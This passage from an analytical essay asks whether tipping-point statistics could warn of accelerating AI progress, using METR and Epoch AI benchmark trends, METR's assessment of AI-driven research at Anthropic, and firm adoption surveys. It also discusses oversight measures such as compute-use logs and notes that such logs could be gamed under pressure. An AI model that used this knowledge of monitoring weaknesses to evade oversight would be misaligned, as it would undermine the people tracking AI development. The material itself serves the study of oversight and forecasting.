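In December, Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in response. Techkoll reports that METR's researchers think Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than in OpenAI's. This may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling. The two companies used different test data, so their curves are not directly comparable.

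### Benchmark scores and the 2024 break

The earlier acceleration, in 2024, has been tested the most carefully. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examines four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on the coding test WeirdML. For each measure, Epoch AI tried eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date. It fitted each curve to the early data, scored the curve's predictions for the next six months, then added one observation and repeated the process.

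Three of the four measures had accelerated. Two straight lines described the data best, one for *reasoning models*, which write out long chains of working before they answer, and one for all other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Developers train them largely by reinforcement learning, which works best where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming. The three accelerating measures mostly cover those two fields, so Epoch AI warns that progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

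WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and recent training has not focused on working under these conditions. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which is too little to rule out a break in the trend.

Epoch AI's result is good evidence of a real break in these measures because it comes from scoring the curves on later data. A commenter on the LessWrong post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* objected that a line with a bend always fits past data better than a straight one because it has extra parameters to adjust, but those parameters do not guarantee better predictions. Several of the accelerating curves predicted about equally well, so the shape of the acceleration remains unclear.

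Individual ECI scores are imprecise. Epoch AI scores Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4. That interval spans about five months of progress at the frontier trend of 16.6 points a year that Ivanov quotes.

### Time horizons under re-analysis

METR calculates a model's time horizon from how long people need for the tasks that the model completes half the time. Nguyen and Fithian re-analysed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). About four people typically attempted each task, but for 29% of the tasks METR had no valid human time and used an expert's estimate instead.

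METR's method assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and found that tasks taking humans 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

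This flat stretch could have made progress falsely appear to accelerate as models passed through it. But when Nguyen and Fithian plotted each model's estimated ability without converting it to minutes, the points almost matched METR's original chart after rescaling. The conversion is therefore unlikely to have caused the speed-up. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially.

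The growth rate is also more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual differences between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR may have had more skilled people attempt the harder tasks, an untested bias that could change the doubling time.

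Whether the horizons apply to ordinary work is also disputed. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares them with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. Real work is messier than benchmark tasks, which need answers that a computer can score. But an 80% horizon also becomes very short if many of the tasks are impossible or badly specified, so the gap is not purely a difference in ability.

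METR's original series stopped in May 2026 with Claude Mythos. The longest tasks in the series take people about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian think it would be difficult to extend. METR's next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), uses a METR Capability Index (MCI) alongside time horizons.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

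Public scores leave out unreleased models and reveal little about what causes progress. METR tried to address both problems by studying Anthropic from the inside. The company gave METR data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and the computing power used for each; benchmark scores for unreleased models; Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work; and forecasts for a future model. METR also interviewed staff.

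*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR concluded capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR judged that AI doing research probably caused most of the acceleration. It also found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent progress from speeding up further.

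Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk. The assessment also says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about how to combine it.

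The public part of the case relies heavily on a version of the ECI that includes unreleased Anthropic models. Mowshowitz accepts that, with public models alone, one could argue that capability jumped once with Claude Mythos and otherwise rose at its old pace. That argument is much harder to defend when the unreleased models are included.

In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong commenter dprkay redraws the chart to allow for a jump at Mythos as well as a change in slope, and finds that the slope rises by a factor of 1.63 instead of two. If the faster trend starts ten weeks after an early version of Mythos, the factor is 1.69. The slope also depends on which models are included. Anthropic's Opus models alone gained 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the larger Mythos models. The two trends cannot both last, because Opus would soon overtake Mythos. dprkay suggests that Opus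 may be catching up partly by learning from the larger model's outputs.

The growth equation gives a rough way to judge the size of METR's estimate. The midpoints of the two periods are about 15 months apart, so a doubling means that the growth rate rose by about 70% a year. If research inputs triple every year and q is 0.6, the inputs alone can explain a growth rate that nearly doubles each year. METR's central estimate is a little below that limit, and its range extends both above and below it. The comparison assumes that ECI points are proportional to the logarithm of software efficiency, which nobody has established.

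### Explanations for the breaks

If AI caused most of the acceleration at Anthropic, it must have added a lot of research effort, because with q at 0.6, immediately doubling the pace of progress takes about 3.2 times as much effort. The fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's engineers reported would be enough, but that figure is probably too high.

The introduction of reasoning models is another possible explanation for the same break. In a reply to METR's findings, posted in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the LessWrong commenter nostalgebraist looked at each company's ECI scores separately. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did not change then, but it doubled in late 2025. Each company had only one such break and improved at a roughly constant rate before and after it.

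On this account, Anthropic began large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. AI coding agents were too weak in 2024 to have caused OpenAI's break, so nostalgebraist questions why a similar break at Anthropic should need a different cause. The effect might also be temporary. The LessWrong post *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* attributes an earlier acceleration in time horizons to reinforcement learning catching up with pretraining in scale. If that catch-up ended soon, it would have moved the longer trend forward by less than a year.

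METR had data that could test this explanation, including how much computing power Anthropic used for reinforcement learning. dprkay quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Even if that is right, the cause could be a shift of computing power from pretraining to reinforcement learning, or better reinforcement learning methods. Of the 11 researchers quoted in the assessment, two mentioned hiring as a major factor. A third favoured an explanation other than AI, which Anthropic redacted.

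Reinforcement learning takes place after pretraining, so it cannot explain the bend in OpenAI's loss. The main alternative explanation is gw's, that OpenAI had a backlog of research and computing power. gw cites OpenAI's Greg Brockman, who described a model codenamed Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. Spud appeared around March 2026, close to the bend. gw estimates that another five to six months passed before GPT-6.2, enough time for another large training run. Anthropic's milder bend fits this explanation, because a company whose loss had kept falling would have had less to catch up on.

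AI-assisted research could explain both breaks, while the alternatives involve one cause for Anthropic's scores and another for OpenAI's loss. But each alternative fits the timing of a known change at the company concerned. OpenAI also uses coding agents. If they were the main cause, one might expect its benchmark scores to have accelerated a second time, but so far they have not clearly done so. METR's view deserves weight because METR saw far more of the evidence than its critics did. The public series alone do not show how much of the acceleration came from AI.

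How progress is measured could also affect both readings. dprkay suggests that ECI scores may tend to form straight lines because benchmark designers react to new models and developers react to new benchmarks. The error bars on the Anthropic chart are large enough that the apparent bend might be noise. The ECI, time horizons and mathematics index all accelerated in 2024, but they share models and kinds of task, so they are not independent evidence of acceleration.

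### Why loss and benchmark scores disagree

In 2024, benchmark scores accelerated while OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. The loss accelerated in early 2026, but the ECI and MCI showed no break then. Using these series to date a critical transition would therefore give a different answer for each.

Reinforcement learning accounts for the 2024 disagreement. Kaplan writes that it produced large gains in capability with almost no change in loss, as in Lorica's comparison of GPT-4o and o3. Ivanov estimated that, at constant loss, the ECI scores of open-weight reasoning models rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year by which the best such models improved. Ivanov is unsure whether the proportion is similar for models from the leading closed companies.

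The disagreement in 2026 is harder to explain, since better pretraining should also raise scores. In a 5 December note summarised by Techkoll, METR's researchers proposed that models differ in how much they benefit from producing more tokens, for example by working through a problem at length, which both the ECI and MCI allow. They suggested that the balance between this skill and pretraining has varied over time across OpenAI's models.

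This could hide a break. Suppose OpenAI's scores rise by 16 points a year throughout. Before the bend, 14 points come from better use of tokens and 2 from pretraining. Afterwards, 6 come from tokens and 10 from pretraining. Pretraining's contribution grows fivefold, but the total stays the same. The break stays hidden only if one source of progress slows about as much as the other speeds up, which would be a coincidence. METR describes such notes as unfinished research that has had less review than its reports.

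A simpler reason may be that too little time had passed, or the ECI was too imprecise, for a 50% increase in pace to show. If OpenAI's pace had risen from 16 to 24 points a year in February, its best model would have been only six points above the old trend by November, slightly less than the width of Gemini 3 Pro's confidence interval.

### Testing the data against the requirements

Early-warning statistics need a series that fluctuates around a stable state. Loss and benchmark scores have trends instead, so an analyst would have to use either the deviations from the trend or the growth rate.

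GPT-4.5 shows why the deviations are a poor substitute. Its loss was well below that of the models around it, and the next models returned to the earlier level. OpenAI had built an unusually large model and then went back to smaller ones, so the speed of the return reflects the company's product decisions, even though it looks like recovery from a disturbance on a chart. A deviation in one model does not carry over to the next, whereas the amount of algae in a lake tomorrow depends on how much is there today.

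The growth rate is the better state variable in theory, but it is very noisy in practice. If each ECI score has a typical error of two points and models come three months apart, the growth rate between two successive models has a typical error of about 11 points a year, compared with a trend of only about 16.6 points a year. Each model's error also pushes the growth rates before and after it in opposite directions, which by itself produces a lag-1 autocorrelation of −0.5. If benchmarks became more precise, the autocorrelation would rise towards its true value, and this rise could be mistaken for an early-warning signal.

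All the series are too short. OpenAI released 13 models in about four years, and at that rate it would take more than 70 years to fill the two windows calculated earlier, which need 126 measurements each. If all 13 models had come before the break and their true autocorrelation were 0.5, the estimated autocorrelation would have a standard error of 0.24, so the series would be compatible with almost any value between zero and one.

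If growth recovers as slowly as in the earlier research-loop example, one model every four months could be frequent enough, but four years of data would cover only slightly more than one recovery time.

Turning a few releases into a daily series does not help detect slowing recovery. In one version of its trend analysis, Epoch AI carries the best score so far forward each day until a new model beats it. This is reasonable for comparing trends, but the repeated scores create autocorrelation even when recovery is not slowing. If the trend is steady and a new record comes every 90 days, the deviations left after removing the trend form a sawtooth with a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.93. With a new record every 30 days, the autocorrelation is 0.81 and the variance is one-ninth as large. More frequent releases would therefore make progress look more stable, and a gap in releases would look like an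 approaching tipping point. Series of record-setting models also leave out any model that falls short of the previous best, which removes many of the setbacks an analyst might have used to measure recovery.

The variance of time horizons can also change when the variance of models' abilities does not. Tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard, so a small difference in ability within that range produces a large difference in horizon. If difficulty rises with human time a quarter as fast there as elsewhere, the same variance in ability produces 16 times as much variance in the logarithm of the horizon. Variance would therefore rise as models entered this range and fall as they left it. Running the models more often on the same tasks would add little information. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of sets of repeated runs, the runs all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60%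 if the runs had been independent.

### Detecting a break and forecasting one

Epoch AI's study fits trends but does not compute the variance or autocorrelation of the residuals, so it does not test whether either indicator rose before the 2024 break. It would have had few data points to work with. For its ECI forecasts, Epoch AI waited until June 2024 so that it would have at least four or five points for each curve. METR's first suggestion that growth in time horizons had sped up in 2024 was based on six data points, according to *METR Time Horizons*, and METR treated it as speculative until it had more models.

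Finding a break in a trend takes time because the analyst needs data from after it. Suppose an index rises by 8 points a year, then by 16, and individual models scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of about 2 points. A model released six months after the change would be about 4 points, or two standard deviations, above the old trend. One such result could still be chance, so a careful analyst would wait for the next model. In practice, the public has learned of changes later than that. The trend in OpenAI's loss bent in February 2026, and the company published the data in November. METR also published its assessment of an acceleration at Anthropic in November 2026, though the acceleration began around October 2025.

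Testing a curve on later data does not make it an early warning. Epoch AI's best description requires knowing which models are reasoning models, so nobody could have used it before such models existed. The hyperbola comes closer to a forecast because it gives a date on which the measure reaches infinity. The curve that Masuda fits to variance also gives such a date, but Epoch AI's hyperbola extrapolates the trend itself and contains no information about recovery.

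Experts did not reliably foresee the breaks either. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration at Anthropic. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

Companies have better information for forecasting than any public series provides. Kaplan writes that loss can be used to predict how strong a model will be after pretraining, and Anthropic gave METR forecasts of a future model's results. A company also knows when it is about to expand reinforcement learning or finish a delayed training run. If either of the ordinary explanations is right, a company could have used that knowledge to anticipate a break without any change in variance or autocorrelation.

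The explanations also lead to different predictions. If a backlog bent OpenAI's loss curve, the slope should become shallower once the company has used it up. If reinforcement learning caused Anthropic's break, the new pace should hold steady or slow as the method matures. If AI is doing more and more of the research, progress should keep accelerating at both companies, beyond what their growing staff and computing power can explain.

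## Adoption of AI by firms and institutions

The research loop has a fold only if investment responds to progress in a particular way. Adoption can have a fold more easily, because many technologies become more useful as more people use them. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described this kind of threshold in 1978.

### How falling costs could tip adoption

Let x be the share of firms that use AI, and let F(x) be the share for which using it would pay if x already did. If each firm reconsiders its decision once per unit of time on average, then

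dx/dt = F(x) − x

Adoption is steady where F(x) = x, and the recovery rate there is k = 1 − F′(x). The slope F′(x) is the number of other firms that each new adopter directly causes to adopt. When the slope reaches one, k is zero and the steady state disappears.

A convenient choice for F is

F(x) = 1/(1 + exp(c − βx))

where c is the typical cost of adopting and β is how strongly other firms' adoption raises the payoff. Both are measured relative to how much firms differ from each other. At a steady state, F′(x) = βx(1 − x), so

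k = 1 − βx(1 − x)

Since x(1 − x) is never more than a quarter, a fold requires β to be above 4. With β = 6, adoption responds to falling costs as follows:

| Cost c | Share of firms using AI | Recovery rate k | Critical mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 2% | 0.88 | none |
| 3.0 | 7% | 0.61 | 50% |
| 2.7 | 12% | 0.35 | 34% |
| 2.6 | 18% | 0.13 | 25% |
| 2.585 | 21% | 0 | 21% |

When the cost falls below 2.585, adoption climbs from 21% to 96% even if the cost falls no further. It would collapse again only if the cost rose above 3.415. Slowing appears late, as it does in the lake. k halves only after the cost has fallen about 86% of the way from 4 to the fold.

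The critical mass is the unstable state. If a subsidy or a fashion pushed adoption past it, adoption would keep growing by itself. At a cost of 3, the push would have to raise adoption from 7% to 50%, but at a cost of 2.6 it would only have to raise it from 18% to 25%.

With β = 3 there is no fold, and adoption rises smoothly as costs fall. But k still drops to 0.25 when half of firms have adopted, so an observer would get a false warning of a jump. With β = 0, firms ignore each other and k is always 1, but adoption still follows an S-shaped curve if costs fall steadily. An S-curve is therefore not evidence of a tipping point. β could be negative if AI mainly gives a firm an advantage over its rivals. Each new adopter would then reduce the payoff for the next, and disturbances would die out faster.

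The size of β for AI is an open question. *Positive Tipping Points* (Alkemade, Constantino and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual sources of such feedback: people copy and learn from each other, products get better and cheaper as sales grow, and other companies build products that work with them. All three plausibly apply to AI, as do the opposing forces it lists, such as habits, professional standards and training designed for the old way of working.

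### Electric cars as a test

The closest real test concerns electric cars rather than AI. Boulton, Buxton and Lenton (2025), in *Early opportunity signals of a tipping point*, looked for critical slowing down in the UK's market for used electric cars. They call the signals "opportunity" rather than "warning" signals because they would welcome the change. Their state variable was the daily share of advert views on the car-selling website Auto Trader that went to electric cars, from the start of 2018 to July 2023. They had independent reason to expect a tipping point because Norway's car market had already switched to electric cars.

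Interest in electric cars spiked five times. The first two spikes followed government announcements in 2020 about banning new petrol cars, the third followed a fuel shortage in 2021, and the last two followed jumps in fuel prices in 2022. The time each spike took to fall three-quarters of the way back grew more than sixfold between November 2020 and June 2022. In two-year sliding windows, lag-1 autocorrelation rose with a Kendall's τ of 0.76 (p = 0.016) and variance with a τ of 0.89 (p < 0.001). Both increases persisted across a range of window lengths and amounts of smoothing.

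This is more evidence than most studies of social systems have, because the return times measure recovery directly and agree with the indirect signals. But each part has a weakness:

- An announcement is over in a day, while high fuel prices can last for weeks. The later spikes may have faded more slowly because their causes did. Boulton and colleagues argue that measuring each return relative to its own spike allows for differences between events, but this corrects for the size of a disturbance and not for its duration.
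- The electric share of enquiries on the site rose from 0.9% in 2019 to 7% in 2023. If fluctuations in views grew in proportion, variance would have risen about sixtyfold with no change in recovery.
- The p-values come from comparison with 10,000 shuffled copies of the data. Shuffling removes all memory, so this test is probably easier to pass than one against artificial records with constant memory.

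Boulton and colleagues also divided the adverts by price. Views of adverts for electric cars priced at £10,000 to £20,000 seemed to tip from December 2022, after both indicators had risen. However, the researchers chose these price bands because they seemed to tip, and most of the trends within individual bands were not statistically significant.

Used electric car sales have since grown quickly, but without an abrupt switch. Electric cars made up 2.5% of used-car sales in 2024, up from 1.7% in 2023, according to char.gy's *Second-Hand, In Demand?*, which cites industry figures. Broker News' *Used electric car market at tipping point* (2026) reports that attendees at a dealers' meeting in July 2026, three years after the data end, were told that the market was at a tipping point. If views did tip in 2022, purchases have lagged behind.

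Global Tipping Points (2023) applies the same indicators to the share of car sales that are petrol or diesel in five countries. In the UK, France, Germany and China, that share fell gradually from 2009 to 2019 and then abruptly in 2020. Both indicators rose before the abrupt fall in the UK, France and China, but in Germany the change in autocorrelation was unconvincing. Neither rose in the United States, which had not tipped. This comparison makes the evidence better than a set of transitions alone, but it rests on only one country. The European Union also tightened its limits on carmakers' emissions in 2020, and a rule with a fixed start date can cause a jump without a fold bifurcation.

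Global Tipping Points is cautious about extending the method to other social changes because suitable high-frequency data are uncommon, it is often unclear which variable to measure, and the signals may come no earlier than a warning from experts. People can also change the system while someone is measuring it, for instance by strengthening whatever keeps the old state in place.

### Wearing down a society's resilience

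The loss of resilience that Kasirzadeh describes is a different kind of transition from a jump in adoption. The damage to society comes from AI that firms and governments already use, so it depends on how far adoption has gone.

In the 2040 scenario, different kinds of damage make each other worse. For example, governments increase surveillance, citizens resist, and governments respond with more surveillance, which weakens democratic institutions. Then a cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash during the blackouts, and years of disinformation have left people too distrustful to cooperate. Countries busy with their own crises can't organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

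Kasirzadeh responds to the objection that nobody could track so many interacting effects by proposing to build the means to do so, including ways to detect early signs of destabilisation. The paper also proposes a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share their findings, as financial regulators do. It does not specify which signals would show that society's stabilising forces can no longer contain an escalating problem.

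Recovery times are the most direct stand-in for resilience, and each kind of damage in the scenario suggests one:

| Kind of damage | Possible measure of resilience | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | How long a false story keeps spreading after a correction | Platforms hold the data and change their own rules |
| Security threats | Time to restore power, payments or hospital systems after an attack | Large attacks are rare and differ in size |
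| Surveillance and lost trust | How fast trust in courts or elections returns after a scandal | Pollsters ask too seldom |
| Economic destabilisation | How long laid-off workers take to find new jobs | Ordinary recessions lengthen it too |
| Violations of rights | How long courts take to clear a surge of complaints | Budgets and new laws change it |

Counts of harm are a poorer choice. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that US employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 announced job cuts in May 2026 and for only 1,265 in October. Employers choose which reason to give, so the variance of this series may reflect their public relations more than the labour market.

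Recovery time measures resilience only if the disturbance has ended, a limitation that also affects the electric-car study. After the 2008 financial crisis, car sales recovered faster in Denmark than in the United States, and in Greece they did not recover at all. Global Tipping Points interprets this as a difference in resilience, but acknowledges that the crisis hit each economy differently. Greece's wider economic crisis continued for years, so its car market was still under pressure when others were recovering.

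Warnings of a social crisis may be easier to find in its causes than in society itself. *Early warning of tipping points in impacts* (Krishnamurthy, Farahbakhsh and colleagues, 2023) reports that autocorrelation in soil moisture has predicted the start and end of food crises up to six months ahead. The equivalent for AI might be the rate of successful cyberattacks on power companies, which could give warning before blackouts occur.

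Kasirzadeh's account is harder to test than a model with one control parameter. *Regime shifts and transformations in social-ecological systems* (Rocha, Schill and colleagues, 2025) explains that when several forces act at once, a system can tip at many different combinations of their levels rather than at a single point. A level of disinformation that is harmless in a rich, trusting country could be dangerous during mass unemployment. Regulators who set a separate safe limit for each risk could therefore miss dangerous combinations.

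The trigger in the scenario, a simultaneous attack on the grids of three continents, is also large enough that it might cause a collapse even in a resilient society. Longer recovery times would show that society was becoming more vulnerable, but nobody could use them to predict when such an attack would come.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread much more slowly than this scenario requires. *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides by Narayanan based on their joint work, divides the process into four stages. Researchers develop a capability, such as large language models. Companies turn it into products, such as AI code editors. Early adopters try them, and eventually people and organisations adapt how they work. Narayanan sees a large gap between models and products, and notes that testing a model does not show whether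 a product built on it is useful. The later stages can go only as fast as organisations retrain staff, rearrange work and satisfy regulators.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, institutions would have more time to repair each kind of damage before the next arrived, which makes the accumulation Kasirzadeh describes less likely. But slow adoption does not rule out a fold. If firms reconsider every five years instead of every year, every recovery rate in the adoption table is a fifth as large, but the fold stays at the same cost. A low β would remove the fold, and β is low when adoption costs differ greatly between firms, as they probably do between a hospital and a software company.

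Current figures show wide but shallow use of AI. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of businesses used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026. Lichtenberg reports that the figure was 25.0% by December 2026, and that 28.2% of businesses expected to use AI within six months. Use was above 60% among computing and publishing firms.

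The polling company Gallup asks employees instead. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in August 2026, 53% used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% daily. In May, 65% of employees in organisations that had introduced AI said it had made them more productive, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how their organisation works. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this gap at an early stage, when people fit a new tool into old routines.

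However, adoption is 2.3 percentage points higher than firms had predicted six months earlier, whereas in mid-2025 it was in line with their predictions. This could be a sign of feedback between firms, since they would tend to underestimate adoption if each overlooked the effect of other firms' adoption on its own. But they would also underestimate it if AI products improved faster than they expected, which requires no such feedback.

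Treating 25% adoption as a tipping point could cause a false alarm. Alkemade and colleagues report that new norms and behaviours can tip in social networks once between 10% and 43% of people have adopted them, most often around 25%. In the adoption model, however, critical mass depends on cost and ranges from 21% to 50%. The share of adopters also depends on who is counted. In late 2025, the Census Bureau's figure was 18% of firms. Weighted by number of employees, it was 32%, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026). *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that a survey of executives found 78% of the workforce was in firms that had adopted AI. Depending on which measure is right, adoption could still be below a 25% threshold or already well above it.

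### Too few surveys for a signal

The Census Bureau's survey, the most frequent of these sources, has asked about AI every two weeks since September 2023. On 17 November 2025, the Bureau changed the question from using AI "in producing goods or services" to using it in any business function. *Firms using AI* (Poleg, 2026) therefore shows the results as two separate series. According to Allen, the new wording immediately raised reported use in manufacturing by 7.5 points. Across all firms, adoption had grown by only 3.9 points in the year before the change. If the two series were joined, the change in wording would look like an abrupt shift in adoption.

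The first series has fewer than 60 readings and the new one has fewer than 30. At one reading every two weeks, the new series will take until about 2035 to fill the two 126-reading windows calculated earlier, if the Bureau does not change the question.

The survey's design also distorts the indicators. Each round draws about 20,000 responses, so a true share of 25% has a typical sampling error of at least 0.3 percentage points. If real fluctuations in adoption are also about 0.3 points, the measured autocorrelation is half the true value. The Bureau surveys six groups of firms in turn, each every 12 weeks, so differences between the groups create a false cycle that repeats every six readings. It also replaces the whole sample every year, which can make the measured share jump.

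Gallup's series is even shorter. According to The Decoder's *Nearly half of US workers now use AI on the job*, Gallup's chart starts in the second quarter of 2023, when 21% of employees used AI. The series therefore has at most 14 quarterly readings so far, and two full windows would take 63 years.

More frequent surveys would not solve the problem if firms are slow to change their minds. In the adoption model with a cost of 3 and one decision a year, a disturbance takes about 1.6 years to shrink to 37% of its size. By the earlier rule, estimating that rate to within 25% requires about 50 years of data. The electric-car study could use two-year windows because people can start and stop looking at adverts within days. The equivalent data for AI would be daily records of how much people use AI products, which are held by the companies that sell them.

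Such records would also come closer to the right state variable, which is the share of work that firms give to AI. The surveys count a firm that uses a chatbot for occasional emails the same as one that has handed over most of its programming, so that share could grow rapidly while the number of adopters barely changed.

### Capability usually moves first

In Narayanan's four stages, capability comes before adoption, so adoption data are a poor source of warnings about capability. For example, after progress at Anthropic sped up in late 2025, Gallup's figure for AI use at work rose by 1, 4, 2 and 1 points in successive quarters, compared with 5 points in the quarter before (Kemp, *AI Use at Work Rises*; later updates in *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*, 2026, and *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*, 2026). Someone watching only these surveys would not have known that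 progress had sped up.

A sudden gain in capability could also lower the cost of adopting AI so quickly that firms pass the fold before critical slowing down can appear, as happens in the second of the two connected lakes.

Adoption can rise before AI progress accelerates in two situations. In the first, customers spend more on AI, which pays for more chips and researchers, although AI companies' revenue would show this sooner than a survey of users. In the second, AI companies assign a larger share of their own research to AI, and this share is the control parameter of the research loop. The Census Bureau's sample of 1.2 million businesses would not reveal such an increase, because only a few of them develop frontier models.

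## What data and decision rules a warning system would need

At the current rate of model releases and surveys, the existing data series will take decades to become long enough for the standard indicators. A warning system would need new measurements, which would differ for each kind of change.

### Abilities: many seeds and frequent checkpoints

For sudden learning, researchers could run the recovery test outlined earlier on two copies of a partly trained network and repeat it with pushes in several directions.

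They would also need similar networks that never make the jump, to count false alarms. Estimating a false-alarm rate of about 20% to within ten percentage points takes roughly 60 such networks. Estimating a detection rate of about 70% with the same precision takes roughly 80 networks that do jump. Zhao and colleagues trained 200 small transformers at each size, so samples of this size are feasible.

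Copies of the model also have to be saved much more often than every 1,000 steps, the interval used for the Pythia models. For a network with 1.5 million parameters, a copy that can resume training takes about 18 megabytes, so 10,000 copies fit on an ordinary hard drive. For a model with 1.8 trillion parameters, one copy takes about 22 terabytes, so a frontier developer would have to compute the indicators during training and keep only the results.

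### Research: a monthly yardstick and a log of computing power

To monitor the research loop, a company would need regular records of its research output, staff, computing power and AI's share of the work. It could measure output by training the same small model every month with its best current methods and recording how much computing power it takes to reach a fixed loss. Releases are a poor measure of output because they come at irregular intervals.

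If each measurement has an error of 5% and efficiency triples every year (a growth rate of 1.1), two years of monthly records would give the acceleration of growth to within about 0.07 a year. That is precise enough for the acceleration test. But if research inputs triple every year, the test's alarm level, qn, is 0.66 when q is 0.6 and 1.54 when q is 1.4, so uncertainty about q would remain a problem. Measurements on a small model also miss improvements that help only large ones, so the company should repeat them at several sizes.

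The use of computing power is easier to log. Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that companies record every job on their chips, including who or what started it, the code and data, and the time on each type of chip. The log would show which experiments AI agents had launched, giving a rough measure of AI's share of the work. Companies would publish totals every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them.

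Dean and Larsen consider the basic version too easy to cheat if companies are under pressure to slow down, but estimate that extra checks could limit the error to about 6%. The measurement depends heavily on which work counts as improving capabilities. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) recommend counting doubtful cases as capabilities work, since missing real capabilities work would be the worse mistake. Changing the definition could create a false break in the data, as the Census Bureau's new wording did, so companies should report under both the old and new definitions for a while.

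Even with a report every two weeks, filling two windows of 126 readings would take almost ten years, so these records would be more useful for estimating the terms of the growth equation than for tracking variance.

### Adoption: many groups at once

A monthly adoption series would take 21 years to fill the same two windows. Sellers of AI products could shorten the wait by reporting use separately for a few hundred combinations of industry and region. An analyst could then subtract each group's usual level and measure the variance across similar groups each month. This works only if the groups influence each other weakly. Sellers should report how much work customers give to AI rather than the number of customers.

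| Change | Useful record | Who holds it | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ability appears | Frequent saved copies from many seeds | Universities for small networks, developers for large ones | Widely spaced copies of some open models |
| Research accelerates | Output, staff, computing power and AI's share of research | AI companies | Loss curves from OpenAI and Anthropic, and some of Anthropic's internal measures |
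| Adoption jumps | Monthly volume of work by industry and region | Sellers of AI products | Surveys of firms and employees |

### What companies have disclosed

OpenAI and Anthropic have published their loss curves. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic also gives a snapshot of how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. It plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company with access similar to that of its own risk assessors.

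METR has had the closest outside view so far. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic showed METR the date each model became available to most employees. These dates matter because a model can speed up research before its release. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. Mowshowitz notes that the evidence Anthropic withheld from the public includes the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Without it, outsiders can't judge how long the acceleration might last.

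Anthropic's reason, that the details could help rivals progress faster, is plausible. A company could protect its methods by publishing an index that starts at 100 and shows only the change in efficiency, though competitors would still learn how fast it was progressing. Pachocki accepted that drawback when OpenAI published its losses.

### Watching what happens after a known shock

Passive monitoring takes so long because ordinary fluctuations are small and their causes unknown. A shock of known size and timing gives much more information. If it moves the state variable R times as far as a typical fluctuation, the recovery rate can be estimated from the variable's return with a relative error of about 2/R. A shock eight times the usual size gives the rate to within 25% after about two recovery times, whereas passive monitoring takes 32 for the same precision. But if the shock is too large,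 the linear approximation fails or the shock itself causes the transition.

Measuring recovery time after a disturbance would work well for networks, which researchers can disturb whenever they like. It could also work for AI products. After a one-day outage, a seller could measure how long customers' use took to return to normal.

Recovery in the research loop is much slower. At the rate of 0.3 a year in the earlier example, two recovery times are almost seven years. However, the immediate effect of a shock could be used to estimate the missing value of q. Suppose a company loses 30% of its staff time and computing power for a month. In the growth equation, that month's progress falls by 19% if q is 0.6 and by 39% if q is 1.4. If the company normally confirms 400 small improvements a month, it would confirm about 323 in the first case and 243 in the second, a difference much larger than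 the chance variation of about 18.

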